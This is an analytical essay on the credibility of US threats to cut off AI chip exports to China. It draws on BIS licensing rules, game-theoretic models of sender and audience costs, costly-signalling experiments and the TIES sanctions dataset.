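# Sender costs and the credibility of threats to withhold AI chips

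## What a threat to withhold AI chips is, and who would carry it out

A threat to withhold AI chips is a form of economic coercion. One government warns another that it will cut off the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models unless the other government takes or stops a particular action. Scholars of sanctions call the government making the threat the sender, and the government whose behaviour it wants to change the target. With AI chips, the sender is usually the United States and the target China. Chinese officials have to judge whether the US would carry out its threat. A cutoff would hurt Americans as well, since chipmakers would lose sales and complain in Washington, and Beijing might retaliate. If Chinese officials expect the US government to back down to avoid those losses, they have little reason to give way.

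A threat's credibility is the probability the target assigns to the sender carrying it out if the target refuses the demand. The target may doubt a sender that is fully determined to act, or believe one that is bluffing. In an imposed cutoff, the sender actually stops shipments. If the threat works, the sender doesn't impose the cutoff and shipments continue.

The target also has to consider whether the sender might cut off the chips even if it complies. Suppose the target would lose *L* from a cutoff and *C* from meeting the demand. Let *p* be the credibility of the threat, and *q* the chance that the sender cuts off the chips even after the target complies. The target's average loss is then *pL* if it refuses and *C* + *qL* if it complies. A target that cares only about average losses will comply when (*p* − *q*)*L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is 100, *C* is 30, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.1,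 then (*p* − *q*)*L* is 40 and the target does better to comply. If *q* rises to 0.3, (*p* − *q*)*L* falls to 20 and the target does better to refuse, even though the threat is just as credible. So a sender also needs to offer assurance, a promise that chips will keep flowing if the target complies, and the target has to believe it.

### The companies and agencies that would have to act

Private companies, rather than the US government, make AI chips. Nvidia and AMD, two Californian companies, design most of the chips at issue in US policy towards China. They rely on other companies to manufacture them, most importantly the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The Henry Fund (2025), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, lists Nvidia's "heavy reliance on TSMC" among the risks of owning its shares. AI chips for Chinese customers are therefore typically designed in California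 and made in Taiwan.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides whether the sale may go ahead. Its power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the president to control exports of "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the act covers foreign companies as well as American ones if the item falls under US jurisdiction.

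A chip made in Taiwan can fall under US jurisdiction through the foreign direct product rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets two tests for advanced computing chips in its *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, and a chip must meet both. A chip meets the product test if it is the direct product of certain US-controlled software or technology, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment is the product of US technology. TSMC's production lines use American equipment, so its advanced AI chips meet this test almost regardless of their design. Under the 2024 wording, a chip met the destination test if the exporter knew it was going to one of a list of countries that included China, or to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China. BIS has since widened the destination test to the whole world, and it kept that scope in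 the tighter controls of November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The word "knows" matters because BIS cannot inspect every order at a Taiwanese factory and depends on manufacturers and sellers to find out who their customers are. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the Chinese technology company Huawei got around the rule by having design firms act as third parties, and TSMC made Huawei's Ascend AI chips as a result. The practical reach of a cutoff is therefore somewhat narrower than its very wide legal reach.

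### How BIS grants, refuses and withdraws licences

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item. The seller applies for one, describing the item, the buyer and the intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles applications under its *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* regulations. Within nine days, it decides the application, returns it or refers it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and BIS treats a department that misses the deadline as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes through a series of committees, each with its own deadline, and a dissenting department can ultimately appeal to the president. The process is supposed to take no more than 90 days, not counting time spent on some steps, such as checking the buyer or negotiating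 conditions.

The application's chances depend largely on which review policy BIS applies. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal, and some lawyers regard this as effectively a ban. Under "case-by-case review", BIS weighs each application on its facts. BIS can close or open a market by switching between these policies, without changing the list of controlled chips. In January 2026 it moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions on the exporter.

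The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may revise, suspend or revoke any export licence without notice under its *Revocation or suspension of licenses* provision, and it may order a shipment already on its way to turn back or unload. BIS can also restrict exports before it publishes a rule. In late August 2022, it sent Nvidia and AMD notices limiting their exports to China, several weeks before it issued the general rule, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*.

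So a target has little reason to doubt that the US government can stop the chips quickly. It will doubt whether the government wants to, and for how long. The licensing procedure doesn't commit the government to maintaining a cutoff, because the discretion that lets BIS withdraw a licence overnight also lets it restore the licence. In 2025, for example, the government restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April and reversed course within months.

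The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not necessarily decide whether to withhold chips. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), its press release for the November 2026 controls, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A foreign government estimating the chance of a cutoff therefore has reason to watch the White House and the Treasury at least as closely as BIS.

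### Threats and denial

A government may withhold chips to slow the other side's progress without attaching any demand. This is denial, not a threat. A target facing a conditional threat ("do this or lose the chips") can keep its supply by complying, but under denial it loses the chips whatever it does, so it has nothing to gain from a concession. In the notation above, *p* and *q* are both close to one, so the difference between them is close to zero.

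Most US chip controls on China since October 2022 have been meant simply to deny it the chips. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it aimed to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips and to develop AI and supercomputers for uses contrary to US interests, such as weapons design and surveillance. BIS did not specify anything Beijing could do to regain access to the chips.

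That rule required a licence for chips in the class of Nvidia's A100 and H100, with a presumption of denial for most applications. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with the speed of the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* used a chip's total processing performance and performance density as criteria, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries and to Chinese-headquartered companies operating abroad. Nvidia responded with three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data fast enough, and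 created new foreign direct product rules to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips. It also added 140 Chinese and China-linked entities to its Entity List, a register of organisations to which exporters may not ship listed items without a licence.

This history is only indirect evidence about threats. It shows that a US administration accepted lost sales for the sake of national security two years running, and again in 2024. But a government may accept those losses to keep chips out of a rival's hands and still not accept them to punish a refusal in an unrelated negotiation. When the goal is denial, the cutoff itself achieves it. A sender making a threat would usually prefer compliance, so if the target refuses, the sender has to give up sales to carry out a threat that has already failed in its main purpose.

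Denial and threats also call for opposite timing. Denial works best as a surprise. When some companies asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for longer notice before new rules took effect, it replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key manufacturing equipment and stockpile parts. A threat has to come with a warning, because the target needs time to comply, but the target can use the same time to stock up. Every month of notice therefore reduces the loss *L* that the sender is counting on.

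A sender that has practised denial for years obviously has its own reasons to stop the chips, which may make its threats more credible but makes its assurances less so. Chinese officials might well conclude that Washington will tighten the controls whatever Beijing concedes. The sender also has less left to threaten with, because the target cannot lose chips that BIS already withholds.

The distinction between denial and bargaining has been less clear since 2025. That May, BIS told makers of chip-design software that they would need licences to sell it to China. In July it dropped the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to US firms. This was much closer to a conditional use of export controls than anything in the rules of 2022 to 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former US officials objected to the administration's negotiating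 over controls, because earlier administrations had rejected Chinese attempts to negotiate over them. A single exchange over software, made while China was applying pressure of its own, is weak evidence of how a threat over chips would go. It does suggest that Chinese officials now have grounds to regard the controls as negotiable.

### Stopping a sale compared with freezing an asset

Governments can also threaten to freeze assets, which is a useful comparison. When a government freezes assets, it orders a bank or another custodian to block property that the target already owns, as the US Treasury did to Russia's central bank in February 2022. The custodian still has the money on its books and has little commercial reason to resist. The target loses the use of the property and cannot easily move it once the order is issued.

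A chip cutoff stops future sales, but chips already in Chinese data centres keep working. The seller bears the immediate loss, and it has the motive and skill to find out what the rules still allow. Nvidia responded lawfully with a series of chips for China, each just under the limit at the time, which steadily weakened the rules' effect. AMD took the same approach.

The government itself has often wanted some of these sales to continue. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* quotes Gina Raimondo, who oversaw BIS as President Biden's commerce secretary, as saying that American companies "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China so long as the best ones stayed out of reach. Restricting the best chips while encouraging sales of lesser ones may make sense as denial, but a threat of a complete cutoff would have to overcome the government's preference for selling.

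Companies need licences from the US government, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who issue them. The Congressional Research Service points out that chip sellers may not want to challenge even a legally doubtful condition on their China sales, since winning in court could lead the government to refuse the licences altogether. But companies also have to satisfy Chinese regulators, who approved an Nvidia acquisition in 2020 on terms that require the company to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. Those terms may help Chinese buyers stockpile processors before a cutoff. In September 2025, the regulators announced that Nvidia had violated the terms.

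The sender's dependence on private companies also makes its costs unusually visible. In a comment to BIS on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the controls would damage American industry and that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap. BIS answered that it "shares concerns" about unilateral controls that put US companies at a disadvantage. It published the exchange in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, which officials in Beijing can read.

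## How a sender's costs make a threat more or less believable

Officials in Beijing can roughly estimate what a chip cutoff would cost the United States by reading American companies' complaints. They then have to judge whether the US government would accept that cost if China refused a demand. Political scientists study such problems with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices.

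### The threat game

In a simple version of the game, the sender threatens a cutoff unless the target makes a concession. If the target yields, the sender gets the concession and keeps its sales. If the target refuses, the sender has to carry out the cutoff or back down.

Whether the sender carries out a threat that has failed depends on three quantities. The sender cost, *c*, is everything the sender's government, firms and public lose from a cutoff. The benefit, *b*, is whatever the sender gains from the cutoff itself, such as slower progress in Chinese AI. The audience cost, *a*, is the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down. Carrying out the cutoff leaves the sender with *b* − *c*, and backing down leaves it with −*a*, so the sender carries out the cutoff when *a* + *b* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 8 and *b* is 3, then *a* must exceed 5.

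Suppose a target would lose 10 from a cutoff and 5 from conceding, and trusts the sender to keep supplying chips if it concedes. It will concede only if 10 times the threat's credibility is greater than 5, so it must think a cutoff is more likely than not if it refuses.

A target that knew *a*, *b* and *c* would know whether the sender was going to carry out its threat. In practice it has to guess, and *a* is probably the hardest to observe because it depends on a leader's standing with voters and allies. Suppose Chinese officials think *a* could be anything from 0 to 8, with every value equally likely. The chance that it exceeds 5 is 37.5%, so they refuse. If the sender cost were 6 instead of 8, *a* would only have to exceed 3, which has a 62.5% chance, and they would yield. The two extra units of expected losses make the threat fail, even though the sender would have lost nothing if the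 threat had worked.

One advantage of a high sender cost is that it makes assurance easier. If *b* is greater than *c*, the sender gains from a cutoff whatever the target does. The cutoff is then denial, and the target has no reason to concede. For a threat to be both credible and conditional, *c* must be greater than *b* but less than *a* + *b*. With *b* at 3 and *a* at 6, *c* must be between 3 and 9. American chipmakers' dependence on Chinese customers makes a US promise to keep supplying those customers more believable, though it weakens the threat to cut them off.

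### Why cheap threats can also fail

Some research on military threats, however, suggests that low sender costs make a threat less believable. In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that the United States struggles to coerce weak states because drones, contractors and a volunteer army let it use force at little cost to itself. A government that risks little by making a threat will make one whether or not it is determined, so other governments can't judge its resolve from the threat.

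Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, questions why an adversary would doubt that the United States would use force if doing so cost it little. He also questions Chamberlain's evidence, which compares eleven US threats during the Cold War, when force was more costly, with eight afterwards. The success rates were 55% and 25%, but Sechser disputes three of the Cold War successes, and without them the earlier rate falls to 27%. With only 19 cases, neither comparison is strong evidence.

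The threat game helps explain the disagreement. A government that is bluffing never incurs *c*, because it backs down when the target refuses. A higher *c* therefore can't deter it from bluffing. Only a cost that it incurs when it makes the threat or backs down can do that. Chamberlain is right that a threat reveals little if it costs nothing to make, but it doesn't follow that a threat becomes more believable when it costs more to carry out. A high future cost weakens the threat, although a cost the sender has already incurred can show resolve.

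In Sechser's reading of Chamberlain's cases, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi expected the United States to use some force and then stop. Sechser thinks they had good reason, since a long ground war was still too expensive for the United States. A chip cutoff also costs the sender more the longer it lasts. Chinese officials might believe that Washington would accept a month of lost sales but not two years. In that case, *c* is a series of costs, and the sender has to decide repeatedly whether to keep withholding chips.

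### Sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can show that they mean their threats. They can sink costs by doing something expensive before the other side responds, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating an audience cost that they will suffer later if they fail to follow through. According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, earlier scholars had often confused signalling with commitment. Sunk costs signal to the target what the sender wants, whereas tied hands commit the sender by changing what it will do.

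Suppose two governments make the same threat. The determined one values the concession at 9, and the half-hearted one values it at 4. If words alone persuaded the target, the half-hearted government could make the threat and gain 4, so the target can't believe a threat just because a government makes it. Now suppose the determined government first incurs a sunk cost of 5. If the target then yields, that government still gains 4. The half-hearted government would lose 1 by doing the same, even if the target yielded, so it doesn't bluff. A target that sees the sunk cost can therefore infer that it faces the determined government. Any sunk cost between 4 and 9 would let the target tell the two apart.

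The target still has to check whether the determined government would carry out the cutoff, because a government can want a concession badly and still be unwilling to punish a refusal. Let *b* be 3 and *c* be 8 for both governments, as before. Suppose that the determined government has promised its supporters this concession, so its audience cost *a* is 6, while the half-hearted government's *a* is 2. For the determined government, *a* + *b* is 9, which is more than 8, so it would carry out the cutoff. For the half-hearted government, the sum is only 5, so it would back down. The payment works in this example because the government that wants the concession more also has the higher audience cost. If the determined government's *a* were 4, it would still want the concession enough to pay 5, but *a* + *b* would be only 7, so it would back down after a refusal, and a target that understood this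 would refuse.

A sunk cost too small to rule out bluffing can still make resistance and war less likely. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, works through a crisis in which a challenger gains 10 if its opponent gives way. Escalating costs a tough challenger 5 and a weak one 11. The weak challenger never escalates, because even victory would leave it at −1. When Slantchev lowers the weak challenger's cost to 7, victory leaves it with 3, so it may bluff if the opponent is unlikely to resist. In the outcome where it sometimes bluffs, the opponent resists 15% of the time. Compared with the case where escalation costs nothing, resistance is down from 50%, the chance of war is about a third as high, and the weak challenger bluffs no more often.

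The payment does not strengthen the sender's resolve, because once the money is spent, a rational government compares *a* + *b* with *c* exactly as it would have without paying.

### Tying hands

Tying hands can turn a half-hearted government into one that follows through. Suppose its president names a deadline on television, which raises *a* from 2 to 6. Now *a* + *b* is 9, and the government will carry out a cutoff it would earlier have avoided. If the target understands this and yields, the government gets its concession and loses nothing. The determined government would also do better by tying its hands, because it would keep the whole 9 instead of spending 5 to earn it. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands creates a greater risk of war.

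The extra risk comes from targets that won't give in to any threat. A target that would lose 12 by conceding and 10 from a cutoff refuses even when it is certain the cutoff will follow. Against such a target, the half-hearted government with its hands tied carries out the cutoff and loses a net 5, when it could otherwise have backed down and lost 2. It may still think the gamble worthwhile. If one target in three is this stubborn, the government gains 4 two times out of three and loses 5 otherwise, for an average gain of 1. Slantchev gets a similar result for war. When the challenger sees a one-in-three chance that its opponent is tough, even a weak challenger escalates, and a third of these crises end in a war that the weak challenger would have preferred to avoid.

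Slantchev adds two warnings that apply well to China. An autocrat may not believe that voters can punish an American president for backing down, in which case raising *a* would not increase *p*, the threat's credibility. A public threat may also make conceding a matter of honour for the target. If conceding after a televised deadline meant a loss of 9 instead of 5, Chinese officials would yield only if they thought a cutoff more than 90% likely.

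An earlier model, in Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), treats a crisis as a contest of endurance in which audience costs rise the longer the public confrontation lasts. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and Fearon expected this to favour democracies. Washington would therefore have an advantage over Beijing in a long public confrontation over chips if American leaders face higher audience costs than Chinese leaders for backing down, which other scholars dispute.

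Leaders may not want to tie their hands. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues from Cold War crises and alliances that leaders avoid doing so because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. They prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free to back down. Reiter points out that every alliance since 1945 has wording flexible enough to let its members stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. He limits the argument to commitments to fight, where a mistake can be catastrophic. A chip cutoff would hurt the sender much less than a war, and a government can reverse it, so leaders have less to fear from tying their hands. But because they can reverse it, they also commit themselves to less. A president could stop the chips on the promised date, satisfy the domestic audience and restore the licences a month later.

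### Sanctions as signals

A sanction can signal what the sender might do next. Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, build their theory on this idea and argue that democracies are badly placed to use sanctions this way. Democratic leaders tend to tie their hands through public commitments, but they also face pressure at home to design sanctions that cost their own country nothing. Such sanctions show little resolve, so they give the target little reason to take the leader's public commitment seriously.

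Lektzian and Sprecher found that the use of military force became significantly more likely after a sanction, and that democracies were highly likely to end up in a militarised dispute. Governments probably impose sanctions more often in disputes that are already heading towards force, which may partly explain these findings.

The theory suggests a weakness in partial chip cutoffs. Suppose Washington banned only chips that Nvidia could replace with a slightly slower version. Chinese officials would readily believe the threat, because Washington's cost, *c*, would be small. But they would lose little if Washington carried it out, and they would learn almost nothing about whether Washington would accept the much larger cost of a complete cutoff.

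Resolve also depends on how many future disputes the two sides expect. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* presents a model in which a sender that expects frequent disputes with the target is willing to use economic coercion even if it is costly, while a sender that expects few makes threats only if its own costs are minimal and the target would suffer significantly. But a sender that expects frequent disputes is also less able to obtain concessions, presumably because the target fears that giving way now will weaken it in the next dispute. The United States and China both have reason to expect many more disputes, which should make Washington readier to threaten and Beijing less willing to yield.

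Information about resolve may explain only some successful threats. In *Coercion, Information, and the Success of Sanction Threats*, Whang, McLean and Kuberski (2013) also consider another explanation, the common interests of the sender and the target.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ in both when the sender pays and under what condition. The sender pays a sunk cost in advance, whatever it does later, but pays a tied-hands cost afterwards and only if it fails to act. Varying the timing and the condition separately gives four kinds of cost. Quek called the two new ones installment costs and reducible costs.

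| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on carrying out the threat? | Example in a chip dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Before the target responds | No | Sales that chipmakers lose for good during a pause in licensing |
| Tied-hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it backs down | A president's public promise to end licences on a set date |
| Installment | Later, often over years | No | Staff and equipment for tracking exported chips |
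| Reducible | Before the target responds | Yes: the sender offsets some or all of it by carrying out the threat | A stockpile of rare earth magnets in case China retaliates |

In Quek's example of a nuclear base abroad, building the base is a sunk cost and running it for decades is an installment cost. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the same scheme to AI policy. It classes tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres as installment costs, and licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms as sunk costs. For chips, the sunk-cost label fits the expense of setting up a licensing system better than it fits the lost sales, which continue for as long as the rules do.

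The weakness of installment costs is that the sender may stop incurring them. Quek distinguishes costs the sender can escape from those it cannot, and suggests that the sender may need to tie its hands to make the escapable ones believable. The United States can escape the continuing loss of Chinese sales under its export controls, since BIS can restore the licences, so Chinese officials will probably discount any losses that Washington merely says it will keep accepting.

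Reducible costs are the most interesting for chips, because they lower *c*. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters. The shelters cost money upfront but reduce the losses from a war, so they make a threat to fight more believable. A stockpile of rare earth magnets would do the same for a chip threat. A sender with *a* at 4, *b* at 3 and *c* at 8 would back down, because *a* plus *b* is 7, which is less than 8. If it spends 2 on magnets that would save it 2 when China retaliates, *c* falls to 6 and the sender will carry out the cutoff. A sunk cost of 2 would have left *c* at 8.

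Quek describes three ways in which a signal can reduce later costs:

- The sender can prepay part of the bill, for instance by compensating chipmakers before a cutoff for sales they would lose in one.
- It can make an investment that lowers the total, as with the magnets.
- It can accept political criticism now that will turn into credit if the confrontation comes. A president who raised taxes to pay for the stockpile would be unpopular at first, and would look farsighted if China then stopped exporting magnets.

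During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, for example, Soviet intelligence reported that US hospitals had received orders to prepare for casualties, a step that would have reduced American losses in a war. According to Quek, this report was among the key intelligence that reached the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev just before he wrote to propose a settlement. Reports of a higher US military alert and an imminent invasion reached him at about the same time, so the effect of the hospital order alone is hard to judge.

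A sender can also prepare too much. If its preparations brought *c* below *b*, it would gain from a cutoff whatever the target did, and its assurance would no longer be believable. In the example, that would happen once the preparations saved it more than 5.

Most real measures mix several kinds of cost. During a pause in chip licences, the lost sales are a sunk cost, and announcing the pause publicly adds an audience cost. If Chinese customers switch to other suppliers in the meantime, American companies also have fewer sales left to lose, which lowers *c*. In Fearon's models, where each signal carries only one kind of cost, leaders never bluff, though he recognised that real leaders sometimes seem to. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) shows that bluffing becomes possible when one action both sinks costs and ties hands, as mobilising an army does. A target therefore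 has less reason to treat a mixed signal as proof that the sender will carry out its threat.

Mobilising an army weakens the opponent's position because it raises the sender's chance of winning. A pause in chip sales, or a public deadline for one, instead hurts the sender by giving the target a reason to stockpile chips and find other suppliers. If those efforts reduce what the target would lose in a cutoff from 10 to 6, it will yield only if it thinks a cutoff is more than 83% likely. If they reduce the loss below 5, the target won't yield even to a completely believable threat.

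### Signals that support a promise

Senders can use the same four kinds of cost to support an assurance. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. In their models, sunk costs and installment costs don't help rivals tell a restrained government from an aggressive one, because the aggressive government has even more to gain from being trusted and will accept any cost the restrained one accepts. Tied-hands and reducible costs can work, but only if they are at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. They suggest, among other things, that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a place it doesn't control, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it broke its word.

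The argument about sunk costs was made for a much more extreme problem than a trade dispute, but it applies here too. Suppose two senders value a concession equally. After getting it, one will keep supplying chips, while the other secretly plans to cut them off because its benefit from the cutoff, *b*, is greater than its cost, *c*. The dishonest sender gains both the concession and the benefit of the cutoff, so it will match any sunk cost that the honest one is willing to bear. A sunk cost can therefore help make a threat credible, but it doesn't help make credible the accompanying promise to keep supplying chips if the target concedes.

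Patell and Guest also point out that leaders and their aims change, so a signal that is true of today's government may not be true of the next one. A target that expects a more hostile administration may therefore refuse to comply even if it fully believes the threat.

### Quek's experiments

Quek tested the four kinds of cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They all read about a country X that threatens war unless a country Z withdraws from disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one kind of cost and one of three levels (0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly), with about 140 people in each group. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

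| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

At the low level, a cost of 2, only reducible costs raised credibility. For the other three kinds, average credibility fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Quek suggests that a small cost may look half-hearted. A cost of 10 clearly raised credibility when it was sunk and raised it somewhat when it tied X's hands. The rise for installment costs, from 4.00 to 4.35, could easily be due to chance. Quek thinks people may have discounted costs that X would bear only in the future.

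The advantage of reducible costs is consistent with the threat game, since a sender that recovers its money by acting has one more reason to act. But even when all four signals cost 0, their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording must have affected people's answers. In the tied-hands version, X would pay "a cost of 0" if it fulfilled its threat, which some readers may have taken to mean that the war would be free. The reducible signal at a cost of 2 scored 4.04, less than the tied-hands signal at a cost of 0. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how credibility changes as each kind of cost rises than of which kind is most credible overall.

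For chips, the most useful finding is that people can respond to the structure of a cost as well as its size. The experiments cannot show how large the effect would be on Chinese officials, because the participants were Americans with nothing at stake, judging a war between two invented countries with no history. Quek told them exactly what X had paid and, in the reducible version, that X would get all of it back by acting. Officials in Beijing would have to estimate both amounts, and a stockpile of magnets would probably recover only part of its cost. They would also know how Washington had behaved in earlier disputes and would see chipmakers lobbying against the cutoff. It may matter less that the participants were not officials, since Quek cites a 2018 study by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon in which political elites responded to costly signals much as the public did.

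The survey also measured whether people believed the threat, not whether they would give in to it. Earlier experiments by Quek (2016) come closer to measuring whether people give in, because participants played a signalling game for money. As the theory predicts, players with high resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, which was large enough in theory to separate them from the other players. But receivers gave way no more often when the sender had paid the cost than when the sender had not.

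## What past sanctions threats show about sender costs

Past disputes are a better guide than Quek's experiments to how governments respond to real threats because, unlike the participants in the experiments, those governments have to guess what the sender will do and suffer if they guess wrong. But researchers who study only imposed sanctions will miss many of the threats that worked.

In 1991, the United States wanted Israel to stop building settlements in the Occupied Territories before a peace conference in Madrid. Israel had asked the United States to guarantee $10 billion of loans from commercial lenders for housing, and President George H. W. Bush's administration threatened to refuse unless the building stopped. Israel eventually gave way. *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) uses the dispute as an example of a successful threat, one that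 a list of imposed sanctions would leave out. Refusing the guarantees would have cost the US government no money.

Leaving out cases where the target concedes before sanctions are imposed makes economic coercion look weaker than it is. Suppose governments threaten 100 targets. Sixty believe the threat, would rather concede than suffer the sanction, and give in at once. The senders impose sanctions on the other 40, and ten of those concede later. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 25%, but the senders got their way in 70 of the 100 cases. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) set out to test a model in which imposed sanctions can't work more than half the time even under ideal conditions, because the targets most open to pressure tend to give in earlier.

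### The TIES dataset

Much of the statistical research on sanctions threats relies on the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset. *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes the expanded version, which has 1,412 cases. Each case has one target, at least one sender and a demand that the target change its behaviour. A threat can be an official's statement, a draft law, or a law that triggers sanctions if the target does something specified. The researchers searched newspapers and news digests for possible cases, wrote a summary of each case and coded it from the summary. If a sender made a threat and the researchers found no further mention of it for a year, they treated the case as over.

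Under this definition, the US chip controls of 2022 would probably not count, because BIS attached no demand to them. The dataset also misses private diplomatic threats that newspapers never reported. These probably include some of the most credible threats, because a target that gave in quietly may have left no record.

Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of the 1,412 cases, or 60%, but several hundred of those sanctions had no recorded threat beforehand. Walentek and colleagues describe the 60% as the share of threatened cases that led to sanctions. Their summary figures imply about 1,050 cases with a threat, and sanctions followed in roughly 46% of those.

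The success rate depends heavily on what counts as success and on how researchers treat the 388 cases that were ongoing or had no clear outcome.

| What counts as success | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The target gave in fully or partly | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| The target gave in or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 40.8% | 56% |

Under the broader definition there were 576 successes, of which 262 (45%) came before the sender had imposed anything.

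TIES also gives a rough idea of how often senders carry out their threats when targets don't give in. Morgan and Kobayashi analysed 625 threats with sufficient data. Targets gave in at least partly to 134 of them (21%), and senders imposed sanctions in 285 of the other 491 cases (58%). A 58% chance of sanctions would only just persuade a target that stands to lose twice as much from sanctions as from conceding.

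The 58% figure is rough for two reasons. Some of the remaining 206 cases ended in a negotiated settlement, so the sender didn't simply back down in all of them. Targets are also more likely to refuse when they suspect a bluff, so the threats they gave in to were probably more serious than the ones they refused.

### Sender cost and the success of threats

The TIES coders used news reports and other accounts from the time to rate the expected cost to each side as minor, major or severe. Morgan and Kobayashi used these ratings to test whether threats fail more often when they would be expensive for the sender to carry out, and found that they did in the simplest model. The coefficient on a major or severe sender cost was −0.685 (standard error 0.302). For disputes that didn't involve international security, this implies a success rate of about 23% when the sender's expected cost was minor and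 8% when it was major or severe.

When Morgan and Kobayashi added controls for trade, alliances, democracy and the clarity of the demand, the effect of sender costs on threat success was no longer statistically significant, and they concluded that the theory had little support. However, the coefficient hardly changed, at −0.607. Missing data on the controls cut the sample from 625 threats to 434, and the standard error rose to 0.379. This looks more like a real effect that the smaller sample was too small to estimate precisely than like evidence of no effect. Their models also leave out the sanction's cost to the target. Sanctions that are expensive for one side are often expensive for the other, and a high cost to the target helps a threat succeed, so leaving it out may make sender costs look less harmful to threats than they are.

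Results in this research depend heavily on which controls a model includes. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, therefore tested every combination of 18 factors proposed by earlier scholars, running 262,143 models on an earlier version of TIES that covers 1971 to 2000. When they analysed threats and imposed sanctions together, a higher sender cost appeared to help in about half the models and to hurt in the other half. They again found no systematic effect of sender cost when they looked at 664 threats separately.

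The pattern is faint partly because few threats would cost the sender much. On a scale where minor, major and severe costs score 1, 2 and 3, the expected sender cost averages 1.056 across the 875 rated cases in Walentek and colleagues' summary of TIES. At that average, at most about 50 cases had a major or severe expected cost, so even this large dataset contains little evidence about costly threats.

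Governments also choose which threats to make. A government that would find a sanction too expensive will usually not threaten it unless it badly wants the concession or has already promised voters that it will act. The threats in TIES with high sender costs therefore come from unusually determined governments. If those threats work about as well as threats with low sender costs, the senders' determination may be making up for the cost. A government with high sender costs but ordinary determination could do much worse.

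None of these tests shows directly whether senders back down more often when acting would be expensive. Morgan and Kobayashi's main model of the decision to impose sanctions includes the target's expected cost but not the sender's. They found that democracies were more likely than other governments to impose sanctions after a threat had failed (coefficient 0.487, standard error 0.190). This is consistent with democratic leaders facing audience costs for backing down, but democracies may differ from other senders in other ways.

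### What the target stands to lose

The evidence on the target's cost is much stronger. Walentek and colleagues examined 280 threats that ended without sanctions. Each step up in the target's cost, from minor to major or from major to severe, multiplied the odds that the target would give in by 5.9. A threat with a one-in-four chance of success at a minor cost would have about a two-in-three chance at a major one.

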